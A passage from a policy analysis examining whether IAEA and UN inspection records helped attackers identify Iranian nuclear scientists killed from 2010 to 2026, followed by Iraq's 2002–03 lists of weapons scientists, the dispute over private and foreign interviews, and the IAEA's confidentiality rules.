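| Asghar Hashemitabar, June 2025 | Neither | Iran reportedly gave the IAEA his name | Reportedly | Possibly, through diplomats | Probably by 2019 |
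| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, June 2025 | Neither | None | Reportedly | No sign | Probably by 2012 |
| The other eight on Israel's list, June 2025 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Yes, for at least three |
| Eight people named only by Iranian media, June 2025 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |
| Hossein Jabal Amelian and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, February 2026 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Probably |
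| Ali Fouladvand, March 2026 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Probably by June 2025 |
| Mohammad Reza Kia, by late March 2026 | Neither | None | Unknown | No sign | Unknown |

The Institute counts six scientists killed before June 2025, one more than the table lists. The additional scientist is probably Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in disputed circumstances in 2007.

Of the men who died between 2010 and 2012, Ahmadi Roshan is the most likely to have been in the IAEA's files. According to BASIC, he was deputy director of the Natanz enrichment plant and ran its procurement department. Natanz was under safeguards, so inspectors could easily have known him, and Iranian media said after his death that he had recently met some of them. But foreign intelligence services could also have identified him through his purchasing, since procurement managers often buy equipment from abroad and these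 services had been watching Iran's nuclear purchases for years.

Hashemitabar's case fits Iran's claim better than any other. The Institute cites an Associated Press report of December 2011, which said that Iran had identified him to the IAEA as someone who worked in the nuclear programme but had put him off limits for questioning. The report, whose sources were diplomats, described him as head of the defence ministry's detonation group. His name and role could have reached the press through someone at the IAEA, a government the IAEA had briefed, or a diplomat who had heard them from Iran.

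Even so, Hashemitabar died more than 13 years later. The United States had sanctioned him in 2019 for research at SPND, the defence ministry organisation that Fakhrizadeh had led, so Israel almost certainly knew about him by then. If the article did expose him, it may have drawn attention to him early on, but it can hardly have been Israel's only source by 2025.

In Seddighi Saber's case, an intelligence service may well have given his name to the IAEA rather than learned it from inspection records. In April 2012 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung named him as one of two men who had assisted Shahriari and Abbasi with a weapons-related experiment. Its intelligence sources said that the IAEA knew who the two men were. At least one intelligence service therefore had his name by then.

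The IDF (2026) announced that its opening strike in the war that began on 28 February 2026 had also killed Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND, and Mozaffari-Nia, a former chairman. A month later, an airstrike killed Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, and members of his family, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). He had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife.

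Kia was much more obscure. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev (2026) found only a few research papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017. His mother said he had died in an attack. It isn't clear how the attackers knew of him, or even whether he was the target.

The list for 2026 is incomplete. In March, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Israel had just killed two more nuclear scientists. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) quotes him but does not name the scientists, and its list of recent deaths includes men who died in June 2025.

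### How many of the dead were on a list

Without the eight people whom only Iranian media named, the table covers 20 deaths: five from 2010 to 2020, eleven in June 2025 and four in 2026. Two of the 20 people, Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh, were on the UN list before they died. The IAEA had also named both in its 2011 report.

Adding the other eight lowers the share to 7%, but they make a poor sample. One was Hashemitabar's wife, herself a chemical engineer. Another, an AI specialist, may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. A third has almost the same name as one of the eleven and could be the same man.

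The share of listed people who were attacked depends heavily on whom the count includes, so Iran could accurately cite a high figure and its critics a low one. Of the 43 people on the UN list, attackers targeted two as nuclear scientists, or about 5%. The share is 20% among the ten people whom the UN described as scientists or by their technical work, and 100% among the two it called "scientists".

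(Qasem Soleimani and at least one other general on the list also died in attacks, but as military commanders.)

A person can also stay on the list for years without being attacked. Eslami, one of the most visible people in Iran's nuclear programme, has been on it since 2008. According to The Jerusalem Post, he was still making public statements in late November 2026.

The Institute gives enough detail about the eleven scientists on Israel's June 2025 list to compare a UN listing with other things they had in common.

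| What applied to them before they died | Number of the eleven |
|---|---|
| Work for SPND or a connection with it | 11 |
| A known university post | 10 |
| Work on the AMAD Plan | 9 |
| US sanctions | At least 7 |
| A mention in the nuclear archive Israel took in 2018 | At least 4 |
| A name that the IAEA reportedly held | 3 |
| A place on the UN list | 1 |

The Institute compiled these details after the deaths, partly from intelligence that governments had shared with others, so some of the connections with SPND may reflect Israel's view of the men. Even so, a connection with SPND describes the group far better than a UN listing does. Israel could in theory have learned from an IAEA leak who worked at SPND, but it clearly didn't choose these targets by reading the UN list.

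The American sanctions list matches the deaths much more closely. The US sanctioned five of the seven men in 2019, the year after Israel took the archive, and probably drew on what Israel had found. If a public list did help the attackers, the American one was more useful than anything the UN or the IAEA had published.

### Why the overlap does not prove cause

A government choosing whom to list in order to restrict a weapons programme and a government choosing whom to attack in order to destroy it will both pick the programme's important people. Their lists will share names even if neither government has seen the other's.

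Scientists on a UN list could be killed at a much higher rate than other scientists even if the attacker never read the list. In a hypothetical country with 2,000 nuclear scientists, 100 are important. An attacker kills 20 of those 100 and nobody else, and the UN independently lists ten of the same 100. On average, two of the ten listed scientists would die, or 20%, compared with 18 of the other 1,990, or 0.9%. The listed scientists would be about 22 times as likely to die.

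A fairer test would compare equally important scientists, some on the list and some not. Abbasi and Shahriari come close. Together they had led a project on reactor accidents, which the Institute regards as a way to study how a nuclear explosion develops, and they had worked on the same weapons experiment. Attackers targeted both men on the same day in November 2010. Only Abbasi was on the UN list; he survived and Shahriari died. One pair can't show whether being listed raises the risk, but the attackers evidently could find a scientist the UN had not named.

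The order of events can also rule out a sanctions listing as the cause. The United States imposed sanctions on Seddighi Saber in May 2025, but Israel had probably already chosen him as a target. The War Zone's *Top Iranian Nuclear Scientists Killed By Secret Israeli Weapon* relays an Israeli television report that the scientists had become targets in November 2024. Fouladvand came under American sanctions on 1 October 2025, before his death in March 2026 but more than three months after the attack he survived.

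### Other ways to identify the scientists

The attackers had several possible sources besides the IAEA, and some of them offered much more than a name.

Iran itself has blamed agents inside the country. The Iran Primer, a reference site hosted by the United States Institute of Peace, reports that in October 2017 Iran sentenced a man to death for allegedly giving the Mossad information about 30 key figures in research, military and nuclear projects, including Shahriari and Ali-Mohammadi. Human rights groups have called the trial unfair, so the verdict is weak evidence of how the Mossad learned about the two men. But the verdict is hard to reconcile with President Ahmadinejad's 2011 claim that the names had come from the IAEA. Israel might have had both sources, but then it would not have needed the IAEA to learn the names.

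A second alleged agent knew some of the victims of June 2025 personally. Roozbeh Vadi, a researcher at the Atomic Energy Organization whom Iran executed in August 2025, had written a conference paper with Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Abdolhamid Minouchehr in 2012. According to Alhurra's *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program*, the Iranian authorities said he had met Mossad agents five times in Vienna. State television broadcast what it presented as his confession, in which he said he had sent Israel information about two enrichment plants. Iran has often broadcast forced confessions, so this one may be false. If he did spy for Israel, he could have told it how good his co-authors were and what they were working on, which inspectors might never have learned. The IAEA is based in Vienna, but Alhurra's account does not connect it with the meetings.

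A Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post treated Fakhrizadeh's killing as evidence of how deeply Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran. It also reported that operatives inside Iran had helped Israel target senior military commanders in June 2025. Iran's supreme leader has ordered an overhaul of the country's intelligence system, which suggests he believes much of the problem is inside Iran.

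Israel's best documentary source was probably the nuclear archive it took from Tehran in 2018. It contains internal AMAD Plan records, including minutes that attribute remarks to individual scientists. According to the Institute, the plan's technical committee met over eight days in August and September 2003 to decide how to shrink the programme and hide what was left. Abbasi urged his colleagues to separate "overt" from "covert" activities. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, who died in June 2025, insisted that neither side would lose staff.

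Minutes like these are far more useful than a personnel declaration, even one that gives roles. They show who sat on the top committee, who proposed what and whom the others listened to. A reader could use them to rank people, which would have helped Israel cut its list of 100 scientists to about a dozen.

The archive can't explain all of the killings. Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari appear in the same minutes, but both had been dead for more than seven years when Israel obtained the archive. Most of the published records date from 2003 or earlier, so Israel would have needed newer sources to learn who was still working. Kia began his doctorate in 2010, so he is unlikely to be in the archive.

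Four of the men in the table, Fakhrizadeh, Abbasi, Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari, had been linked on paper even earlier. According to the Institute, they were among the more than 200 experts from ministries, universities and industry who helped draw up a plan for Iran's nuclear development in the 1990s. Any participant, or anyone with a copy of the attendance list, could have given all four names to a foreign government.

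Much less is public about intercepted communications. In May 2012 Iran announced that a virus known as Flame had infected government computers and tried to steal data. The Iran Primer cites a Washington Post report that Israel and the United States had used the virus to gather intelligence. Flame could have collected names, but no published evidence links it to a particular killing. Whatever their sources were, dozens of Israeli military intelligence researchers had followed the scientists for years, according to the television report relayed by The War Zone.

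Three of the June 2025 victims had published papers with Shahriari: Minouchehr and Zolfaghari, who both wrote with him on how neutrons travel through materials, and Feghhi. An analyst who read about Shahriari's assassination in 2010 could have found all three by looking up his co-authors.

The papers usually do not show whether a scientist did secret work. Tehranchi had published more than 98 articles and was president of a large university. A neighbour told PBS that people in the building knew he was a physicist but not that he mattered to the government. Israel could have identified Tehranchi without any intelligence, but it needed intelligence to connect him with the weapons programme.

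Together, these sources are enough to explain how the attackers identified the scientists killed in June 2025 without a leak from the IAEA. There is much less public evidence about the killings from 2010 to 2012. For instance, nobody outside the services involved knows how the attackers chose Rezaeinejad, but there is no public evidence that the IAEA ever had his name.

### What remains of Iran's case

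Iran could argue that, even if the attackers already knew of a scientist, the IAEA's records helped them confirm who he was, judge his importance or justify attacking him. This more modest claim is much harder to dismiss than the claim that they first learned of him from the records.

The IAEA could have helped confirm a name without breaking its rules or intending harm. Its staff questioned the state that had supplied the "alleged studies documentation". If they asked at length about one engineer and ignored another, that state's officials could have guessed that the agency had also heard about the first one elsewhere. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it is a normal risk whenever an investigator goes back to an informant.

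The fact that governments supplied much of the information is also a weaker defence than it looks, because each of the more than ten contributors presumably knew only part of what the others had sent. The IAEA combined their contributions with its own research and Iran's answers, then published an account of the programme's structure from 1989 to 2011, with a chart. A government that had supplied a few procurement records could then see where the buyers fitted in, and governments that had supplied nothing could also see the programme's structure. The report named few people, but a reader who already had names could have used the chart to work out which of them mattered.

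The report might also have led readers to people it did not name. It linked its unnamed foreign expert to nanodiamonds, and two of the men killed in June 2025, Saeed Borji and Akbar Motalebizadeh, had published a 2009 paper on making them with explosives. A literature search on the subject could have turned up both men. Israel did not need this clue by 2025 because it had the archive, which records both men at an AMAD meeting in August 2003. The clue would have been valuable in 2011 to an adversary that knew less.

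It is harder to show that a UN listing made an attack easier to justify. A government can cite a listing as a sign that other countries also considered the person dangerous, which may soften criticism abroad. But 18 of the 20 people in the count had never been on the UN list when they died, so the attackers evidently didn't think a listing was necessary.

Finally, the IAEA or one of its employees may have passed on names in secret. A successful secret transfer would leave no public trace, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that it never happened. That evidence has become somewhat stronger since June 2025, when Iran announced that it had seized a large Israeli archive. Iran has a strong reason to publish any document it found that shows the IAEA handing over scientists' names, but no such document has become public.

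A leak would probably do more damage now than in 2010. Attackers then targeted a few scientists, most of whom specialists could have named. In 2026 an Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target", including laboratory staff and their potential replacements. An attacker with that aim needs the names of people who have published little and have never been on a sanctions list, and a full staff list would supply them.

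## Iraq's list of weapons scientists and the interviews of 2002 and 2003

Iraq gave UN inspectors staff lists of this kind between December 2002 and March 2003, as Security Council resolution 1441 required. Iraqi officials complained that the inspectors were collecting names for foreign spies. This complaint was better founded than a similar one they had made in 1991.

### The files of 1991 and UNSCOM's ties to intelligence

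In September 1991 an IAEA team led by the American inspector David Kay searched buildings in Baghdad that belonged to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which had the cover name Petrochemical Project 3. Iraq was still denying that the programme existed. The inspectors found many documents, including personnel records, and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days. Iraqi officials argued that the records would put the staff in danger from foreign intelligence services. They let the team leave with the documents once it agreed to a joint inventory.

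The danger to scientists was real. In 1980 an unknown attacker in Paris killed an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme, and many people blamed Israel. Iraq also had a strong motive for keeping the records from inspectors, because they showed who worked in a programme it said did not exist. There is no public evidence that anyone used the records to attack a scientist.

Iraq's suspicions of UNSCOM, which dealt with the other weapons, were partly right. In early 1999 the American press revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM would also have struggled to keep a name from the governments that supported it. According to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, those governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and paid their salaries. One of them also helped to provide its encryption,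 which the inspectors thought was less essential for keeping out countries with the best codebreakers than for keeping out Iraq. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC had a good system for registering documents, and some were "lost, misplaced or stolen".

A government could therefore have obtained names from UNSCOM without anyone deciding to hand them over. Blix (2003) told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* that UNSCOM knew of over 3,500 people associated with Iraq's past chemical, biological and missile programmes.

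### What resolution 1441 demanded

Paragraph 7 of the resolution gave inspectors the right to the names of present and former staff of the weapons programmes and the associated research, development and production facilities, with no minimum rank. UNMOVIC's spokesman in Baghdad read it more narrowly and expected a list that ran from the top down to scientists and engineers, according to a Guardian report in Dawn.

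Paragraph 5 of Security Council Resolution 1441 let the inspectors interview anyone they wanted, at a place of their choosing and without an Iraqi official in the room. They could also take people out of Iraq for an interview and help their families travel with them.

In paragraph 10 the Council asked governments to recommend people to interview, and told the inspectors to report the results. A government that recommended someone could therefore hope to learn about that person from the results. The resolution contains no rule about who may see the names.

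### A list of more than 500 names

On 12 December 2002 Blix wrote to General Amir al-Saadi, Saddam Hussein's top scientific adviser, to ask for the names. On 28 December Iraq delivered a list, which had over 500 names according to a joint UN statement published by the IAEA (2002). CBS News' *Iraq Gives UN List Of Scientists* reported that the list was in Arabic and that copies went to New York and Vienna, where UNMOVIC and the IAEA had their headquarters. Three weeks earlier, Iraq had sent its 12,000-page weapons declaration to the Security Council as well as to the two bodies. There is no sign that it sent the Council the list of names, so the Council's member governments probably had no official copy.

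Blix was not satisfied with the list. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (Blix, 2003), he counted 117 people for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles, and pointed out that Iraq had left out people named in its own earlier declarations. The 393 names were about 11% of the number UNSCOM had known about. Iraq sent more names over the next eleven weeks.

| When | Whom Iraq named | Number |
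|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2002 | Staff of all four programmes | Over 500 |
| By 27 January 2003 | Additions to the first list | About 80 |
| 12 February | People who destroyed chemical weapons in 1991 | 83 |
| By 6 March | Staff of current missile programmes | 685 |
| 14 March | Further staff of the past chemical programme | 183 |
| By mid-March | Key staff of the past nuclear programme, with current workplaces | 430 |

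Some people probably appear in more than one row. The table is also incomplete, since Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports 31 lists for UNMOVIC alone.

The nuclear list was the most complete. The IAEA thought it covered "the great majority of essential staff", according to its final account, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry later quoted. The chemical list was much less complete. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) noted that Iraq had named fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for the whole chemical programme, while the inspectors' database had more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at a single site. Eight days later Iraq sent another 183 names.

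UNMOVIC could spot these gaps because it already had many of the names, which made the list a useful test of Iraq's honesty. Iraq did badly, and it was natural to suspect that it was hiding people who were still making weapons. But most of the lists explicitly stopped in 1991, and it later emerged that Iraq had no hidden chemical or biological weapons programmes. A list can also be incomplete because of poor records, a narrow reading of the question or reluctance.

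Iraq's list probably added little to the exposure of most people who had worked in the programmes before 1991, because UNSCOM had already collected thousands of names and had American and British experts on its staff. The inspectors knew much less about the four years after UNSCOM left, so the list revealed more about the 685 people in current missile work and about where the 430 nuclear staff now worked.

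UNMOVIC also wanted employment records going back to 1998. On 6 January 2003 Saddam Hussein complained in a speech that the inspectors were making lists of scientists, which he called intelligence work. Three days later Blix replied that this was "very far from the spy operation" some Iraqis had described. He explained that Iraq could support its claim that the programmes had ended by showing that its former weapons staff had moved to peaceful jobs. This was a good reason to collect the records, but a scientist's current workplace is also among the most useful things for an attacker to know. To avoid that risk, the inspectors had to guard the records well.

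### Interviews in private, with a witness or on tape

The inspectors could use the list to request interviews, but they could not use it to make anyone talk. On 24 December, before the list arrived, the IAEA had held the first interview of the new inspections, with a scientist at a technical university in Baghdad. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* reported that the inspectors picked an office at random and used no cameras or recorders. The scientist asked for an Iraqi witness to join him.

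The second interview, three days later, led to a public dispute. In a press statement, the UN spokesman in Baghdad named the interviewee, a metallurgist, and said the man had given details of a military programme that had attracted attention as a "possible prelude to a clandestine nuclear program". The metallurgist told reporters the next day that he had never worked on anything prohibited. The spokesman then explained that the IAEA had known this all along and had wanted to ask him about aluminium tubes.

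This press statement exposed the metallurgist more than a place on Iraq's list would have, because the list went to two headquarters and the statement went to the world's press. It also attached a suspicion to his name that the inspectors did not hold.

UNMOVIC insisted on seeing people alone and without a tape recorder, and for two months it got nowhere.

| Date in 2003 | Asked by UNMOVIC for a private interview | Private interviews held |
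|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 people | 0 |
| Late February | 28 people | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 requests | 14 |

The figures come from Blix's briefings, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) and Arms Control Today. The last row counts requests, and UNMOVIC asked some people more than once. About a quarter of the requests led to an interview on UNMOVIC's terms.

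The IAEA was more flexible. It interviewed 17 people at places it had chosen. At first they refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then they agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped, and eventually two of them spoke in private without a tape. The IAEA (2003) describes a case in late January in which inspectors and Iraqi officials flew by helicopter to a facility in the north, where the inspectors hoped to interview someone in private. The person declined to speak privately, and the inspectors held the interview with an official present. Squassoni counted more than nine private IAEA interviews in February alone, a figure that must include taped ones.

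Many people were willing to meet the inspectors but wanted a record of the interview. In March a chemical researcher came to see UNMOVIC but insisted that the interview be taped, so UNMOVIC called it off. According to the IAEA, it was the fifth interview since 28 February to fail because of a condition set by the interviewee. Nine others had gone ahead in that time.

Blix suspected that interviewees wanted evidence that they had not said anything the authorities would dislike. If so, even a scientist with nothing to reveal had good reason to refuse a private interview. If he truthfully told inspectors in private that the programme was over, and they raided a new site the next morning, he could not prove that they had not heard about it from him. A tape or a witness would clear him, so inspectors would have been wrong to treat a demand for one as a sign that he had secrets.

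Whether scientists agreed to private interviews also seems to have depended on what the government wanted. On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept them. Three people who had refused then agreed just before Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, returned to Baghdad on 8 February. Nobody else agreed for about three weeks, until seven people accepted in the week before Blix's March briefing, when war was very close. A scientist who met the inspectors alone because his government told him to was presumably not much freer to speak than one with a minder beside him.

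The private interviews that did take place were long. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes one of about four hours with a senior scientist, and two of about two and a half hours each with a missile expert and a chemical engineer.

### The dispute over interviews abroad

The United States argued that nobody could speak honestly inside Iraq. American officials believed that perhaps 100 scientists held the important secrets, and wanted the inspectors to take them abroad with their families. The Bush administration offered what amounted to a witness protection programme, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. A bill in the US Senate would have given the scientists visas. Some officials suggested summoning people in large groups so that Baghdad could not tell which of them the inspectors really wanted.

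Scientists who revealed secrets were in danger at home. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Council in February that scientists had had to sign papers accepting that they could be put to death for doing so. Much else in that speech proved to be wrong, but the killing of Hussein Kamel after he returned to Iraq had already shown the danger. Some American observers thought an interview abroad would help only if it came with permanent asylum, since a scientist who went home afterwards would still have to face the regime. Even if he took his wife and children with him, he would leave his parents, brothers and sisters behind.

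Blix accepted that interviews abroad might be more credible, but he would take only people who agreed to go. He said it was not the UN's job to entice defectors or abduct people. The UN had no experience looking after defectors and could not give anyone a new country to live in. A scientist's consent would also have meant little if his own government had encouraged him to go and a foreign government was threatening war if he stayed. Diplomats told the Guardian that a refusal to hand over scientists could give Washington its reason to attack.

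Al-Saadi accused the United States of trying to lure scientists away with promises, "or maybe also through threats". He said some Iraqis who had already left had told the Americans what they wanted to hear in return for money and residence permits. He also feared the plan would empty Iraq of scientists.

His concern about false stories was reasonable, although he spoke for a regime that gained from keeping its scientists at home. Several governments had given UNMOVIC reports of mobile factories for biological weapons. Some of these reports came from people who claimed to have helped build the factories, but UNMOVIC had no direct access to the sources. It looked for the factories and found none. The most important source was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

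Nobody went abroad to be interviewed. The IAEA had settled the practical arrangements by the time inspections stopped. Blix told the Council in UNMOVIC's briefing of 7 March that he intended to request such interviews shortly, and the inspectors left eleven days later.

Iraqi scientists could have feared that Baghdad would punish them for what they said, or that a foreign service would try to recruit or kill them because of who they were. Their requests for tapes and witnesses suggest that most of those who refused were worried about Baghdad, since a tape would not protect a scientist from a foreign assassin. The complaints about foreign spies came mainly from the government, which had its own reasons to discourage people from talking.

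The remedies for the two fears also conflict. Exile would have put a scientist out of Baghdad's reach but left him dependent on a foreign government that wanted his secrets. Having an Iraqi official at his interview eased his fear of his own government, but it made his evidence almost useless to everyone else.

### What happened to the scientists after the invasion

American and British forces attacked on 19 March 2003, and within three weeks they had overthrown the regime that the scientists had feared most. The United States had its own list of 55 wanted Iraqis, mostly politicians and officers, which included al-Saadi. He gave himself up in April, after telling German television that Iraq had no banned weapons, and the Americans held him until 2005. They also held two women from the biological weapons programme until December 2005. A chemist died in American custody in early 2004, and Iraqi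 doctors found that he had suffered a blow to the head.

By mid-May 2003, interrogators had questioned numerous scientists and officials without getting any important leads, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organisation of more than 1,000 people, took over the search for weapons in June and questioned many scientists. Kay led it first, followed by Charles Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy.

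The Americans do not seem to have found these people by asking UNMOVIC for its files. The Iraq Inquiry records that in April Washington saw no role for UNMOVIC in the near future. According to a summary of UNMOVIC's next report in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), the occupying forces had not asked UNMOVIC for any information or assistance by the end of May. They had little need to, because the leading scientists were well known from the 1990s and UNSCOM's former staff had gone home with what they had learned.

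The occupying forces could also have found the names in Baghdad. Iraq had compiled the lists itself and presumably kept copies, and soldiers and looters could now enter its government offices. Even perfect secrecy at the inspectors' offices in New York and Vienna would not have protected those copies.

After the invasion, scientists faced a separate danger if they were seen helping the Americans. Kay reported in October 2003 that attackers had shot two scientists who were cooperating with the Survey Group, killing one. The gunmen and their motives are not publicly known, but if Kay was right to see a connection, their recent contact with investigators put the two men in danger. A place on Iraq's list, which was by then almost a year old, would not explain the timing of the shootings.

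In December 2003 the US State Department announced a scheme to pay former weapons scientists for civilian work, modelled on the programmes for Soviet scientists. There is no public evidence that the organisers picked participants from the lists Iraq had given the UN.

Campaigners count several hundred Iraqi academics killed in the years after the invasion. The dead included doctors, historians, lawyers and linguists as well as scientists, so most could never have been on a list of weapons staff. Sectarian militias, criminals and political enemies all had motives. A story that began to circulate in 2005 blamed the Mossad for killing 350 Iraqi scientists and attributed the figure to a secret American report, but nobody has produced the report. Some people on Iraq's lists may well have been among the dead, but showing that the lists played a part would require comparing them with the victims'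 names, and the lists are not public.

### What the interviews yielded

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Iraq had made biological weapons since the mid-1990s. Scientists who had told the inspectors that nothing was left had therefore mostly been telling the truth.

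The IAEA learned the most from its interviews. It reported that most of them had significantly helped it to understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities, even though Iraqis had insisted on taping nearly all of them. It found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. Nuclear inspectors could compare what people told them with equipment, purchases and radiation measurements, and they had a nearly complete staff list.

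UNMOVIC found its first three private interviews informative, according to *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003), but its long list of unanswered questions did not get shorter. Many of the questions were about how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991, when it kept few records and let no inspectors watch. The people who had carried out the destruction were the best remaining witnesses. UNMOVIC had time to interview only a handful of them, and left before it could talk to those who had destroyed the anthrax.

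More interviews of the same kind might not have convinced anyone. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret programme exists. A scientist will certainly deny it if there is no programme, but if there is one, he is frightened enough to deny it nine times out of ten. After hearing a denial, the inspector should be only about 53% sure that there is no programme.

Now suppose that the scientist is abroad and safe, and would deny a real programme only four times in ten. If he could be trusted not to invent one, his denial would raise the inspector's confidence to about 71%. But if one scientist in five would invent a programme to win asylum, a denial raises it only to about 67%. An inspector who hears a confession would also have a 25% chance of being misled. (The numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate was Blix's. He told the Council in June 2003 that the regime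 had cast a shadow over the credibility of every interview.)

Fear also led scientists to hide facts that would have helped Iraq. The Survey Group learned that in 1991 members of the biological programme had poured some of the anthrax into the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. They never told the UN inspectors, because they feared how he would react if he found out. As a result, the quantities they declared never added up, and in January 2003 Blix told the Council that the anthrax "might still exist".

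## Confidentiality rules and whom they protect

Unlike resolution 1441, the IAEA's safeguards agreements and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention have rules about who may read what inspectors learn. Governments wrote these rules mainly to protect their own secrets and those of their companies.

Confidentiality means limits on who may read information. Privacy is a person's claim over information about them, such as a right to see it, correct it or object to its release. Security is whether the limits hold in practice. An inspectorate can keep a scientist's name confidential and still give the scientist no say in what happens to it. Even strict rules don't protect the scientist if a hacker copies the file.

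### The IAEA's rules

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. This duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector can still report to his superiors. It binds only the Director General and the staff. Governments promise in the same article not to pressure the staff, but the article doesn't require them to keep what the staff tell them confidential.

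INFCIRC/153, the template for safeguards agreements, is more detailed. Paragraph 5, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the IAEA to use "every precaution" in guarding companies' secrets and anything else it learns in confidence. The IAEA may not publish or pass on anything it obtained in connection with the agreement, even if nobody marked it confidential. It may, however, give information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but only as far as the IAEA's task requires. The Board may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

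These rules protect companies' commercial secrets, but companies depend on their governments to enforce that protection. In the United States, a company that wants protection for information going to the IAEA has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and give its reasons when it submits the information. The commission then weighs the company's concerns, such as its competitive position, against the American promise to cooperate with the IAEA. The rule is for companies and others that hold nuclear licences or material, so an engineer named in the papers can't use it.

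The Additional Protocol's preamble lists "the rights of individuals" among the things the IAEA must respect, along with health, safety and physical protection. The Protocol doesn't specify what these rights are or how anyone could enforce them.

Article 15 of the Protocol requires the IAEA to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, including principles for handling them, staff employment conditions and procedures for breaches. Iran applied the Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, so it probably can't rely on Article 15 for anything the agency has learned since. It can still rely on paragraph 5 and the IAEA's internal regime, which the Board endorsed in March 1997 and expanded later that year.

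Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, described the IAEA's internal confidentiality rules in a letter to Grossi, reproduced in the agency's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). A state can ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency can't declassify it without that state's consent. Staff may not give unpublished information to any person or government unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. This restriction still applies after they leave the agency, and departing staff must declare that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

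The consequences of breaking these rules are less clear. The IAEA can discipline or dismiss an employee, but it has much less power over a former one. Iran had complained several times about a former deputy director general. In the letter, it asked for a prompt investigation and a report of the findings, but there is no public sign that it got either.

Gharibabadi sent the letter ten weeks after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's assassination. It contains 13 proposals, including ones on how the IAEA labels its reports and who can use the website where members read them, which by Iran's count had more than 1,000 users. Even Iran was treating the information as a secret belonging to the state, since the letter never mentions scientists and brings up people's safety only once, in a general remark about national security.

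### Whether paragraph 5 covers a name from another government

In November 2011 the Board published a report that named Fakhrizadeh and described his career, using what other governments had told the IAEA. Iran thinks paragraph 5 forbids this. It argued in a 2021 letter that everything the IAEA gathers while verifying its programme is confidential, that the words "to the extent necessary" limit how much detail even the Board may receive, and that publication needs Iran's official consent. Iran pointed to its more detailed arrangements with the agency, which allow the IAEA to publish the amounts and types of nuclear material in Iran and a list of the facilities that contain it. On this reading, the IAEA could not publish a scientist's name without Iran's consent.

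Iran went further in a June 2025 note, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), arguing that the Director General's reports should not rely on intelligence from third parties at all, least of all from Israel, which it accused of assassinating its scientists. If the IAEA accepted this, its reports would no longer include names from foreign intelligence. But inspectors would also have to ignore tips like the one that led them to the uranium enrichment papers in Iraq.

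The contrary reading is that paragraph 5 protects what a state has to disclose to inspectors, because states would not accept inspections otherwise. A government that hands over intelligence about Iran does so under Article VIII of the Statute, which encourages members to share helpful information, rather than under Iran's safeguards agreement. Under this reading, Iran would never have had the right to control disclosure of Fakhrizadeh's name.

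The wording of paragraph 5 favours Iran on this point because it covers "any information obtained by [the IAEA] in connection with the implementation of the Agreement". The information doesn't have to come from the inspected state or be true, so Iran could consistently call the claims about Fakhrizadeh both false and confidential. The connection is also hard to deny, since the IAEA collected the intelligence to check whether Iran was keeping its agreement.

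The IAEA has the better case on giving the scientist's name to the Board, because the Board had to judge whether a secret weapons project had existed. That need doesn't justify disclosing the location of his new office.

Publication is the hardest step to defend. Paragraph 5 lets the Board publish summaries about nuclear material if the states concerned agree. That permission would be unnecessary if the Board could publish anything it liked. The agency's defenders could answer that the Board has published reports on Iran for years, and that the Statute requires it to report a breach to all members and to the UN. Long practice can change what a treaty means if the parties accept it, but Iran had been objecting to the release of confidential details since September 2005. And the Board can inform governments of a breach without publishing the report.

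The IAEA Board probably broke paragraph 5 by publishing Fakhrizadeh's name, though no tribunal has ruled on it. Publication can't have added much exposure, because the text had already leaked. If Iran had consented, the IAEA could have published the name without breaking the rule, even if Fakhrizadeh had objected.

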